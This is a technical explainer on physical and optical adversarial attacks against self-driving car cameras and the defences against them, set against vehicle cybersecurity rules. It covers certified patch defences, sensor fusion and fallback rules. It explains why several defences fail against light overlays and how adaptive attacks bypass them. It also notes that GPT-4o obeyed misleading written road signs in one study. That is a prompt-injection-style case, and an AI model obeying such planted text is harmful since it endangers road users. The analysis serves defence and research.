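The control had no sign, so it doesn't show how a sign with harmless words would have affected the decision. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. A conventional sign detector is immune to this attack because it can't follow written instructions, but it is still vulnerable to optical perturbations.

### From the laboratory to the public road

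The strength of this evidence depends on both where the test took place and what the researchers counted.

| Test | Setting | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, robot car | Laboratory | The model told the car to proceed |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Simulator with detection rates filmed outdoors | The car crossed the stop line |
| Liu and colleagues | Controlled site, car with a dashboard camera | The detector made the intended error |
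| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Closed rooftop, four production models | The display did not show the sign |

Even the production-car test did not measure a driving error, because a missing symbol on the display affects the car's movement only if the driver or the software relies on that symbol.

Researchers ran all of these tests, and none involved a robotaxi. The tests can't show whether criminals have used the methods on public roads. An attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because a projection or laser leaves no trace and an investigator might mistake the error for an ordinary perception failure.

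One argument that the danger is overstated is that several things have to go right for the attacker. The pattern has to transfer to unknown software, work at the right distances and defeat the car's tracking or memory, and then the driver has to miss the error. Most attacks on the four production cars failed at one of the earlier steps. A vandal who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can also remove or cover it, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and affects human drivers as well as automated cars.

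The opposing argument is that an attacker doesn't need a method that works on every car. Two patches hid the stop sign from one popular car model in every test run, and other cars of that model may use the same software. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars pass a sign each day and 5 per cent of them are the vulnerable model. If the patch works on 90 per cent of their approaches, and the driver overlooks the sign in 1 per cent of those, a car would fail to stop about once every two days, although few of these errors would end in a crash.

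Sign memory and attentive drivers also can't prevent every kind of error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues, who used patterns on the road surface to make an automated lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. The paper calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware because an attack that fools a detector may not fool the whole system.

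The main difference between the two cases is the driver. In the invented example, drivers catch 99 per cent of the errors. Without a driver, the same patch would lead to about 45 missed stop signs a day unless another part of the system detected them.

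## Defences inside the recognition model

When no driver is there to catch the error, an automated car's software has to resist or detect the attack. Developers can train the recognition model on attacked images, alter each image before the model classifies it, or run the model on many partly masked copies and compare the answers. Wei and colleagues surveyed physical attacks and defences and found that research on these defences concentrates on printed patches, with too little on optical attacks to review systematically. The best evidence on added light comes from Han and colleagues' tests with EvilEye, their display in front of the camera.

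### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on attacked images. It places one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ: E_{x,y} [ max over δ ∈ S: ℓ(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the loss ℓ is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer y. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful change δ in a permitted set S, which is the attacker's problem much as Guo and colleagues state it. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that change as harmless as possible.

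In practice, the program holds the weights fixed while it searches for a harmful δ for each training image, then updates the weights on the altered images and repeats. If the search takes ten steps, each with its own gradient calculation, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Wei and colleagues describe this extra computation as an obstacle for large models and add that small models learn poorly from such training.

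Training covers only the changes in S, so the choice of S largely determines what it protects against. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which training on patches in fixed positions did not protect a model from patches whose position the attacker had optimised.

Han and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that uses opaque rectangles. If M is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere, and z is the attacker's pattern, the altered image is

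x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·z

The rectangle hides everything beneath it but leaves the rest of the image untouched, so the model can learn to rely on what remains visible. EvilEye adds a pattern I_p that can cover the whole frame, producing x′ = x + I_p. The pattern may alter every part of the sign, though it hides none of it completely.

A model that has learned to use many parts of a sign, instead of one or two, should also cope better with a weak tint over the whole sign. The table shows the share of frames that the ResNet-50 sign classifier misclassified under each defence.

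| Light | No defence | Training with rectangles | SentiNet | Feature squeezing, best setting | Input randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| 180 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59.2% | 98.3% |
| 300 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 90.5% |
| 600 lux | 100% | 75.3% | 100% | 89.9% | 95.8% |
| 1,500 lux | 92.7% | 26.1% | 87.0% | 28.3% | 92.2% |
| 3,000 lux | 88.7% | 34.3% | 67.5% | 86.8% | 91.4% |

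Training with rectangles made no difference up to 300 lux but cut the attack's success rate to 26.1 per cent at 1,500 lux. Relative to the scene, the pattern is one-fifth as strong at 1,500 lux as at 300, so the training seems to have helped the classifier tolerate stronger patterns, though not ones as strong as those in dim surroundings. Han and colleagues suspect that the benefit was limited because the rectangles cover parts of the image, whereas the attack adds light. They did not test using simulated light patterns in the inner maximisation, which would be the obvious remedy. They also don't report how accurately the retrained classifier classified signs without an attack.

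### Why spread-out dots escape SentiNet

SentiNet detects adversarial patches. It finds the region of an image that most influenced the classifier, pastes that region onto harmless images and counts how often their labels change. It also covers the same area of those images with a meaningless pattern and measures the classifier's confidence, to account for the effect of hiding part of the picture. If the region changes many labels but the meaningless pattern barely lowers confidence, the region is probably a patch.

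EvilEye's pattern consists of 100 soft dots spread over the frame. Suppose, for illustration, that each dot adds 0.1 to a wrong class's score and that the class needs 6 more to win. All 100 dots add 10, which is enough. A region with a quarter of them adds only 2.5, so pasting it onto another image rarely changes that image's label. Han and colleagues give essentially this explanation. In their measurements, the regions SentiNet selected from attacked images changed few labels and looked much like regions from ordinary images.

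### Coarser colours and random resizing

Feature squeezing reduces the number of values each colour channel can take. With eight levels instead of the usual 256, neighbouring values lie 0.14 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding usually erases a digital perturbation of 2/255, or 0.008.

A pattern of light is much stronger. In the earlier example, added light raised a dark pixel from 0.26 to 0.42. With eight levels, these values round to 0.29 and 0.43, so the change remains. With only two levels, both round to zero, which removes the change but also most of the picture's detail. Han and colleagues likewise found that squeezing worked only with very few levels.

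The squeezing results in the table overstate the defence's effectiveness, because they show the best setting at each light level, and an operator would have to choose the setting in advance. The attack's success rate also jumps from 28.3 per cent at 1,500 lux to 86.8 per cent at 3,000 lux, with no obvious reason why doubling the light should make such a difference. A low rate at one light level is therefore weak evidence that squeezing works there.

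Input randomisation resizes each image to a random width between 224 and 240 pixels, then adds random borders to bring it to 240. It never lowered the attack's success rate by more than 10 percentage points. Randomisation can disrupt a fine pattern that has to line up with the network's input pixels, but it moves the sign and the dots together, so their relative positions stay the same. The dots are also large, with a radius of a tenth of the pattern's height, or about 22 pixels if the pattern fills a 224-pixel image. The randomisation moves the image by at most 16 pixels, and a dot of this size still has about 60 per cent of its strength 16 pixels from its centre.

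Blurring has a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues describe BlurNet, which filters fine detail from the network's first layer to defend against stickers on signs. EvilEye's dots are already blurred when they reach the sensor, so such a filter would have little to remove.

### Masking the image twice

The defences above come with no guarantee, but *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) proves that its defence returns the right label for some images whatever an attacker puts in a patch. The proof assumes that the attacker controls one square of limited size, anywhere in the image, and that everything outside it stays unchanged. It holds even if the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence and the model.

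The defence needs a set of masks in which at least one mask covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the distance s between positions and the width m of each mask are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch that covers 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 image is about 32 pixels wide. With six positions along each side, s is 33 and m is 64, so the defence uses 36 masks, each of which hides about 8 per cent of the image. It then proceeds as follows:

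1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask.
2. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one, and classify the image again with that mask and every possible second mask.
4. If adding a second mask never changes the answer, return it. If no answer passes this test, return the most common answer from the start.

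The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely. The image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. The first-round predictions therefore can't all agree on a wrong label.

A wrong answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right label. If the most common first-round answer is wrong, the first-round mask that hides the patch will still produce the right label as a minority answer. Adding any second mask leaves that label unchanged, so the defence returns it.

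On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images that met the condition for a guarantee against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, was 62.1 per cent. Certified accuracy can only be measured on a labelled test set, because checking the condition requires the true label. A car can therefore run the defence on a new sign but can't check whether the guarantee holds for it.

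### Certified accuracy on traffic signs

The condition is harder to meet on signs, where a few small digits often determine the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German signs, with digital patches covering 2.4 per cent of the image. With an ordinary ResNet-50, it certified only 4.8 per cent of the images. On a smaller network, a single mask over the centre raised the error rate to 50–59 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for a mask at the edge, and none of the 651 speed limit images met the condition.

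Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. They left the defence itself unchanged, so the proof still applies.

| Classifier | Clean images, with defence | Certified accuracy | Attacked images, no defence | Attacked images, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
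| Small network, trained with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy on attacked images, because the classifiers misclassified the masked copies. Training with masks made the defence useful but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by 2.4 percentage points.

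Saxena and colleagues don't break down the 60.0 per cent by type of sign. The guarantee may still cover few speed limit signs, because no training can recover a number that the masks hide completely. The patch also covers less than half as much of the image as the printed spectacle frames of 2016.

### The cost of the guarantee

With 36 masks there are 36 × 37/2 = 666 different pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. A clean image usually needs only the first 36 classifications, but an attacked one may need all 666. At 30 frames a second, a single sign could need almost 20,000 classifications a second.

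*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that many certified defences need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model. Its defence reduces this by splitting the network. Each feature in the early layers depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. The defence runs these layers once and applies the double masking to their output, so only the later layers need repeating. The fastest versions ran about as fast as an undefended network, and their certified accuracy was more than 18 percentage points higher than that of earlier fast defences. More accurate versions were slower.

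*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking and reports a certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 62.1 per cent for PatchCleanser. Its masks cover every possible patch position k times, and if the predictions on the masked images disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly k times. But the paper's four theorems concern only where to place the masks and how many are needed, and don't prove that the vote returns the right label.

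There is reason to doubt that the voting rule always works. With k = 6, six masked copies are free of the patch and give the right label. If the patch lets a seventh copy give the right label too, the count is no longer exactly six, and the defence falls back on the most common answer, which may be wrong. The saving in computation is also doubtful. For a 2 per cent patch, Lyu and colleagues' formula requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies, more than PatchCleanser's maximum of 666. The 75.5 per cent is not comparable with PatchCleanser's figure until someone proves that the voting rule works.

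### The assumption that an overlay breaks

PatchCleanser's proof depends on one equation. If m is a mask that covers the patch, and ⊙ means that the mask blacks out its part of the image, then

x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m

When a mask covers the whole patch, the attacked image and the clean image become identical. A pattern of light I_p over the whole frame turns the clean image x into x′ = x + I_p, and the two masked images still differ wherever the mask leaves the pattern visible. If EvilEye's 100 dots are evenly spread, a mask that hides 8 per cent of the image removes about 8 of them, leaving about 92 in each masked copy.

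All 36 masked copies might then give the same wrong answer, which the defence would return in the first round as though the image were clean. Only a mask covering the entire picture would be guaranteed to remove the pattern. Splitting the network doesn't help either, because the pattern corrupts features everywhere.

An overlay that violates the certificate's assumptions may still fail to fool the classifier, but the certificate no longer applies. The same is true of a large coloured film on the lens, flicker stripes across the frame and a projection that fills the sign. Several separate stickers also violate the assumption of a single patch, although Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal analysed an extension to two patches.

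### Purifying the image

Image purification tries to remove the perturbation before classification. One approach adds random noise to the image to mask a faint perturbation. A diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy images into clean ones, then reconstructs a plausible image without the perturbation.

A broad blob of light is much harder to hide with noise. Suppose the noise has a typical size of 0.1 per pixel and the blob brightens an area of 20 × 20 pixels by 0.16. Averaging over those 400 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √400 = 20, to 0.005. The blob is then 32 times as strong as the noise, so it remains visible to the diffusion model. The model might still remove the blob as unnatural, but ordinary photographs contain similar-looking lens flare and coloured reflections.

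Wei and colleagues describe DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model against patches. It first locates the patch by comparing how well the model restores different parts of a noisy image, since patches and ordinary areas behave differently. The model then generates new content for that area, guided by text. An overlay may leave no clean area for comparison, and regenerating the whole image would mean inventing what the sign shows. Wei and colleagues list tests of DIFFender on digital and physical patches and stickers, but none on projected or added light.

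### Help from large vision models

A vision-language model learns from pictures and their descriptions, so it may recognise a stop sign by a broader set of features. But running a large model on every frame is slow. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead uses written descriptions to guide the training of small sign classifiers.

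On German signs, a normally trained ResNet-18 classified 96.0 per cent of ordinary images correctly but only 61.4 per cent of images with adversarial shadows. Training with the descriptions raised accuracy under shadows by 12.5 percentage points, to about 74 per cent. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, accuracy under shadows fell by 6.4 points instead, so the meaning of the text mattered. Across networks, the gain under shadows ranged from 3.3 points for Swin-T to 12.5 for ResNet-18. On American signs, the training helped most against attacks with light, raising accuracy by up to 13.2 points.

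The researchers also put a printed patch on a speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. The new training corrected errors at some distances, but one sign is a very small test. Even after the largest improvement on German signs, the classifier misread about a quarter of the shadowed ones.

A simpler way to use knowledge about signs is to check whether the model's conclusions are consistent. KEMLP, another defence in the survey by Wei and colleagues, uses logical rules to combine several observations. The word "STOP" is enough to identify a stop sign, and a stop sign must have an octagonal outline. If the main classifier reports a speed limit but other models find an octagon and the word "STOP", the rules make a stop sign the more likely answer. An attacker then has to mislead several models consistently, although a pattern over the whole frame could affect all of them at once.

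Using the large model itself as the classifier has its own weaknesses. GPT-4o followed misleading written signs in experiments by Burbano and colleagues. Researchers have also begun to design lighting attacks for such models, as in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026).

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker redesigns the attack with knowledge of the defence. If a program G alters the image before classification, the attacker includes it in the calculation and minimises

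E_g [ s_y(F(G_g(x + δ))) ] + λ · d(x + δ)

where s_y is the score of the correct class, and the average covers any random choices g that the defence makes. The last term applies if the system also has an attack detector. It penalises patterns with a high detection score d, and λ sets its weight.

An attacker can target input randomisation with expectation over transformation, including resizing and borders among the transformations. Feature squeezing stalls gradient-based attacks because rounding gives the same output for most small changes to the input, which makes the gradient zero. Images that fool the model still exist, and the attacker can look for them by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, or with a search that needs no gradient, such as the coarse search Han and colleagues used to place their dots.

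A test with one attack can therefore show that a defence fails, but not that it works. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may exist, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. For the mask-trained ResNet-50 of Saxena and colleagues, worst-case accuracy on the test images is between 60.0 and 85.7 per cent. For the ordinary ResNet-50 with the same defence, it is between 4.8 and 74.6 per cent, so accuracy under attack is a very poor guide to the worst case. The upper limits are loose because Saxena and colleagues designed their patches on the undefended classifier and placed each at a random location.

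Han and colleagues appear to have used the same light patterns against every defence. Where a defence failed, this makes the result more convincing, because the attack succeeded without being adapted to that defence. But the figure of 26.1 per cent after training with rectangles is probably too optimistic, because an attacker with access to the retrained classifier could optimise a new pattern against it.

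### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A detector like SentiNet also has to stay quiet when nothing is wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary frames. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the number of false alarms is

0.01 × 30 × 3,600 = 1,080 an hour

or one every 3.3 seconds. If a car drives for an hour a day and meets one attack a year, its detector will raise about 394,000 false alarms for that one attack. A driver would soon ignore them, and a car without a driver could not stop for each one. To raise only one false alarm in 100 hours, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one frame in 10.8 million.

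Combining frames helps if errors are independent from one frame to the next. Suppose the system sounds an alarm only after five flagged frames in a row. If each frame has a 1 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. At 30 frames per second, that is about one false alarm in 93,000 hours.

But real errors tend to cluster. A faded sign, a low sun or a shadow may confuse the detector for a second or more. If the 1,080 flagged frames come in runs of 30, there are 36 runs an hour, and each triggers an alarm under the five-frame rule. Waiting for longer runs would prevent some of these alarms, but at 50 km/h a car travels 14 metres in a one-second delay. An attacker who needs only a few frames, for example to create a false sign that the car then stores, could finish before the alarm.

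Comparing frames may be more useful against patterns on or near the lens, which stay in place while the sign grows and shifts in the image. Averaging many frames would blur the scene and leave the fixed pattern visible. A display that changes its pattern for every sign would show up more faintly in the average, and a pattern projected onto the sign would not show up at all because it moves with the sign. Dirt on the lens would trigger the same alarm as a sticker, but either is a reason to inspect the camera.

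## Defences in the camera and the wider system

A recognition model can only work with the image it receives. Changes to the camera can keep some perturbations out of that image, and comparing the image with data from other sensors can reveal some of those that get through.

### Countermeasures for each physical cause

| What the attack relies on | Countermeasure | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
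| Sensitivity to near infrared | Infrared cutoff filter | No infrared night vision; visible light still passes |
| Rows exposed one after another | Longer exposure | Motion blur; too much light by day |
| Rows exposed one after another | Global shutter | More expensive sensor; flicker can still brighten whole frames |
| Regular frame timing | Small random shifts | New firmware; harder to synchronise with other sensors |
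| Exposures taken one after another | Rejection of the odd exposure, or a sensor that takes them all at once | Less detail in dark areas, or new hardware |
| Access to the lens | Inspection and obstruction alarms | False alarms from dirt and rain |

The infrared filter is the most complete of these remedies. When Kühr and colleagues added one, their spinning infrared display no longer caused any errors. But a security camera that lights a dark yard with an infrared lamp needs the light that the filter blocks. Many such cameras move the filter aside at night, which makes them vulnerable again just when it is dark enough for the attack. A car loses less by keeping the filter on because it has headlights. It could also compare images from a filtered and an unfiltered camera, because a bright disc that appears in only one of them is probably infrared.

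A longer exposure weakens the stripes from a flickering lamp but blurs moving objects. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves across the image at about 420 pixels a second. The sign blurs by 0.2 pixels in an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, 1.7 pixels in 1/250 and 8 pixels in 1/50. The attack by Sayles and colleagues stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. The blur at 1/250 is tolerable, since a stop sign at that distance is 76 pixels wide. But that exposure admits eight times as much light as 1/2000, so in sunshine the camera would need a smaller aperture or a grey filter. Much longer exposures would also help the spinning infrared display to draw its full shape.

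Domeke and colleagues, who developed the pulsed-light attack FLASH, suggest shifting the start of each frame or exposure by a small random amount, but they did not test this. The shift should disrupt GhostStripe, which needs steady stripes from frame to frame. It would do little against the attack by Sayles and colleagues, who designed their flicker to work with an unknown starting time.

A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so neither a flickering lamp nor the pulsed laser that L-HAWK uses to activate a printed patch can produce stripes in the image. Each pixel needs extra circuitry to hold its charge until the sensor reads it, which raises the price. A global shutter doesn't protect against FLASH if the camera still merges successive exposures.

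### Rejecting a corrupted exposure

A camera that takes several exposures can check each one before merging them. Domeke and colleagues built a filter that measures the brightness of a short, a medium and a long exposure and compares each with its value in clean or recent frames. If one value is abnormal, the filter gives that exposure a weight at or near zero, and the software merges the other two. In the earlier example, a pulse turned three measurements of 1 into 1, 1 and 31. Dropping the 31 brings the estimate back from 11 to 1.

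The filter rejected the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases and rejected no clean ones. It reduced the median deviation in brightness from 60.46 to 12.60 per cent.

Domeke and colleagues tested the filter only on simulated night scenes. They made the exposures from these scenes, corrupted only the long one and merged them in their own software. They could not test the filter in a commercial camera's firmware. The filter rejects at most one exposure, so a pulse that reached two would still affect the picture. The unoptimised prototype added a median delay of 109 milliseconds, longer than three frames at 30 frames a second.

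The defence made no false rejections in the clean test, which is encouraging, but it could still make many in daily use. If that test also had 756 independent cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent, or one false rejection every eight seconds at 30 frames a second. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in lighting may also make exposures disagree.

Rejection may even partly serve the attacker, because a camera that has to drop the long exposure in every frame loses detail in dark areas. Some newer sensors avoid this problem by recording bright and dark ranges at once, for example with a split photodiode in each pixel. Domeke and colleagues don't expect FLASH to work directly on such sensors.

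### Inspecting the lens

Software can partly repair the picture from a damaged lens, but the results are poor. He et al. tested two flare-removal programs against their scratched-lens attack. At night, the scratches made vehicles appear 23.0 per cent farther away on average, and the programs reduced this only to 21.5 and 19.6 per cent. They worked better by day, leaving 30 to 45 per cent of the error in distance, but one of them erased real headlights and a lamp. The network that estimates distance took 14.6 milliseconds per frame on its own, using a data-centre graphics card. Flare removal raised this to about 50 milliseconds with one program and 170 with the other, while a camera at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds.

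Training the depth network on attacked images didn't help much either. When He and colleagues searched for new scratches to fool the retrained network, these shifted its depth estimates about as much as before. They conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optical path itself, but leave its design to future work.

A mechanic inspecting a car's cameras would notice a display or sticker on a lens, but a scratch is visible only from certain angles and looks like wear. The car could do part of this inspection itself by comparing cameras with overlapping views. EvilEye's glass and grey filter let only a twentieth of the scene's light reach the camera, so its image would be far darker than an untouched camera's unless the exposure was much longer. A scratch barely dims the picture, so this check would miss it.

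Obstruction alarms have to tolerate ordinary dirt. The plain coloured films that Zolfi and colleagues tested hid so many objects of every kind that software should easily detect the films. Their optimised patch was more selective in what it hid, and raindrops might also trigger an alarm sensitive enough to detect it.

### Checking distance over time

Software can check distance without a depth network by comparing successive frames. The width of a stationary obstacle in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, and the car measures how far it has driven. Suppose an obstacle 20 metres away is 40 pixels wide. After the car drives 6.9 metres towards it, which takes half a second at 50 km/h, the obstacle is 61 pixels wide. If it had started 26 metres away, the false distance in the strongest daytime test of a scratched cover, it would have grown only to 55 pixels. The software could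 detect that difference.

The same check could expose an added lens. The lens shrinks the obstacle's image by roughly the same factor in both frames, so the ratio of the two widths still gives the true distance. For a moving vehicle, the software also needs the relative speed, which radar can measure.

A search for marks that stay in one place is simpler, but it would miss a scratch's streak that moves with the target's headlamps.

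### A detector for phantoms

Nassi and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence in GhostBusters, a detector for the projected pictures they call phantoms. It uses only the car's camera. Four small networks each examine one property of an object that the main detector has found:

- **Context:** whether the object belongs in its surroundings, such as a sign on a post instead of a tree
- **Surface:** whether the texture looks real or the wall or road shows through
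- **Light:** whether the object is unusually bright
- **Depth:** whether it moves between frames as a solid object in that position would

A fifth network combines their outputs. Nassi and colleagues reported that the detector caught 99.4 per cent of phantoms without rejecting any real objects. An attacker has to fool several networks at once, which is difficult with a flat patch of light on a road. GhostBusters was not designed to detect the false-sign posters by Ma and colleagues, which would be harder to catch because they reflect daylight as a real sign does and can hang where a sign might.

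### When two cameras share a weakness

A second camera allows software to calculate distance from geometry. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is larger for closer objects. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives this inverse relationship from similar triangles. If f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the cameras and d the disparity, the distance to the object is

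z = f·b / d

To find d, the software compares a point in the left image with points along the same line in the right image and chooses the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes what happens when a pattern repeats every s pixels. If C(x, d) is the mismatch at point x for disparity d, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

for any whole number n. One stripe looks like the next, so several disparities fit about equally well.

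For example, let f be 1,000 pixels and b 12 centimetres. A surface 10 metres away then has a disparity of 12 pixels. If its stripes are 4 pixels apart in the image, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels also match, and the software may place the surface 15 or 7.5 metres away.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) announced a study of this weakness led by Sara Rampazzi, with two Japanese universities. Her team found it in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Rampazzi notes that ordinary objects, such as a striped fence, can cause the same error without an attacker.

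The announcement reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but it gives no error rates. The team will present the paper in November. *DepthVanish* found that simple repetition within a small patch had almost no effect. The estimated distance to a patch 7 metres away was 7.1 metres, so the paper used more structured patterns. The pattern's design evidently matters, and the depth software probably does too.

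Other attacks also mislead stereo cameras. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed a texture for a three-dimensional object that made stereo models estimate the wrong depth. He and colleagues describe an earlier attack, DoubleStar, which aimed two strong lights at a stereo pair to create a false disparity. They themselves produced a false surface by scratching the cover of only one camera in a pair. A second camera is therefore not an independent check when the final estimate depends on matching both pictures.

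The Florida team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed site. A third camera at a different spacing could also help rule out false matches. In the example above, a pair 30 centimetres apart would have a disparity of 30 pixels, and the nearest false matches, at 26 and 34 pixels, would give distances of 11.5 and 8.8 metres. Of the nearest candidates from the two pairs, only 10 metres appears in both.

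### What maps, lidar and radar can confirm

Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so stripes on an obstacle don't confuse it the way they can confuse a camera. Chi, Msahli and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that lidar can determine an object's size, shape and speed, while cameras are better at recording colour. Lidar is expensive and works less well in rain, snow and fog. Radar works better in bad weather and can measure distances up to about 200 metres.

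Lidar can detect a sign-sized panel beside the road, but it generally can't read the sign, so it can't distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80. It can detect the housing of a traffic light but not which colour is lit. For a false-sign poster, lidar would confirm that a real panel is there, which could wrongly support the camera's reading.

If a map shows a stop sign where the camera finds none, the car can slow down and look again. But maps miss roadworks and recent changes, so a car can't dismiss every sign that isn't on the map. The table shows which checks could expose each type of attack, judging by how the attack works.

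| Attack | Frames over time | Another camera | Map | Lidar or radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign | Only if the reading changes | Unlikely if both run similar models | Yes, if the sign is mapped | Panel only, not its content |
| Projected pedestrian | Yes, from its movement | Yes, from its depth | No | Yes, no solid body |
| Pattern on one lens | Yes, if it stays fixed | Yes, if software compares the pictures first | Missing or misread signs | Hidden objects, not sign content |
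| Scratch that shifts distance | Yes, from the obstacle's growth | Yes, if each camera estimates separately | No | Yes |
| Flicker or pulsed light | Yes, if it varies between frames | Yes, if timing or position differs | Missing or misread signs | Objects, not sign content |
| Stripes that confuse stereo | Yes, from the obstacle's growth | Yes, at a different spacing | No | Yes |

A second sensor helps only if the software uses its data well. Suppose an attacked camera places an obstacle at 26 metres and lidar places it at 20. A simple average gives 23 metres and hides the conflict. If the software instead weights each measurement by the inverse square of its sensor's typical error, 2 metres for the camera and 0.1 metres for the lidar, the result is 20.01 metres. It should also flag the six-metre disagreement, which is three times the camera's typical error. Domeke and colleagues warn that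 a system may keep relying on a corrupted video stream if the data format is valid and no fault indicator comes on.

A change in light alone, such as a projected phantom, would be much less likely than a solid object to deceive both a camera and a lidar. Chi and colleagues argue more broadly that an adversarial example for a camera model can't also mislead a lidar model, because the two process different kinds of data. That is too strong as a general rule, since He and colleagues cite an attack that used 3D-printed objects against systems combining both sensors.

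### What to do when the camera is unreliable

The safest response depends on which information is in doubt. If only the content of signs is unreliable, a car can keep to the last confirmed speed limit or the one on the map. If it can't find the lane, it may have to hand control to the driver. A driverless car can slow down, leave a larger gap and stop somewhere safe if its other sensors show a clear path.

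Braking hard at every alarm would be dangerous because, as Rampazzi notes, unexpected hard braking can endanger the vehicles behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car also brakes at 6 m/s², the second needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision. If the first slows at 2 m/s², a gap of 3.4 metres is enough. However, the first car then needs 48 metres to stop instead of 16, so gentle braking is suitable only when another sensor shows that the road ahead is clear. When lidar or radar confirms an obstacle, the car should brake hard regardless of the camera's output.

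A fallback also gives the attacker an easier goal, which is to trigger it. Making a model read a stop sign as a particular speed limit requires a designed pattern, but triggering a fallback may require only an image that looks wrong. FLASH, for example, made the Wyze security camera switch on its low-visibility lighting. Anyone can stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, but a roadside light might stop one car after another from a distance.

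A rule that always follows the stricter of two readings has the same weakness. An attacker could no longer raise the speed limit the car follows, but a false sign could still slow traffic on a motorway. The software can reduce this risk by requiring confirmation from several frames or a second sensor before a large change in speed, but it would then react later to a real temporary sign.

Biometric systems also need a fallback that doesn't help the attacker. A phone that rejects a suspicious camera image asks for the passcode, so a thief might shine a light at the camera to make the owner type the code in public. A border gate can send uncertain cases to an officer, but someone who triggers many alarms could overload the staff.

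### Vehicle rules and technical standards

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity requirements for the approval of new vehicle types. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, it has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

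The manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, add proportionate protections and test them before approval. The approval authority also tests a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks and report the results at least once a year. It also needs a certificate for its security management system, valid for up to three years, which the authority can withdraw. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to suppliers, such as camera makers.

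It is less clear how far these duties extend to optical perturbations. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a road sign does not touch any of them. But its list of threats includes interference with sensors, and manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so a careful assessment should include optical attacks. The regulation does not specify which patterns or lamps to test, or set a maximum success rate for attacks. It does require data that help investigators analyse attacks. For a projection that leaves nothing at the scene, those data would be of little use without the camera's images.

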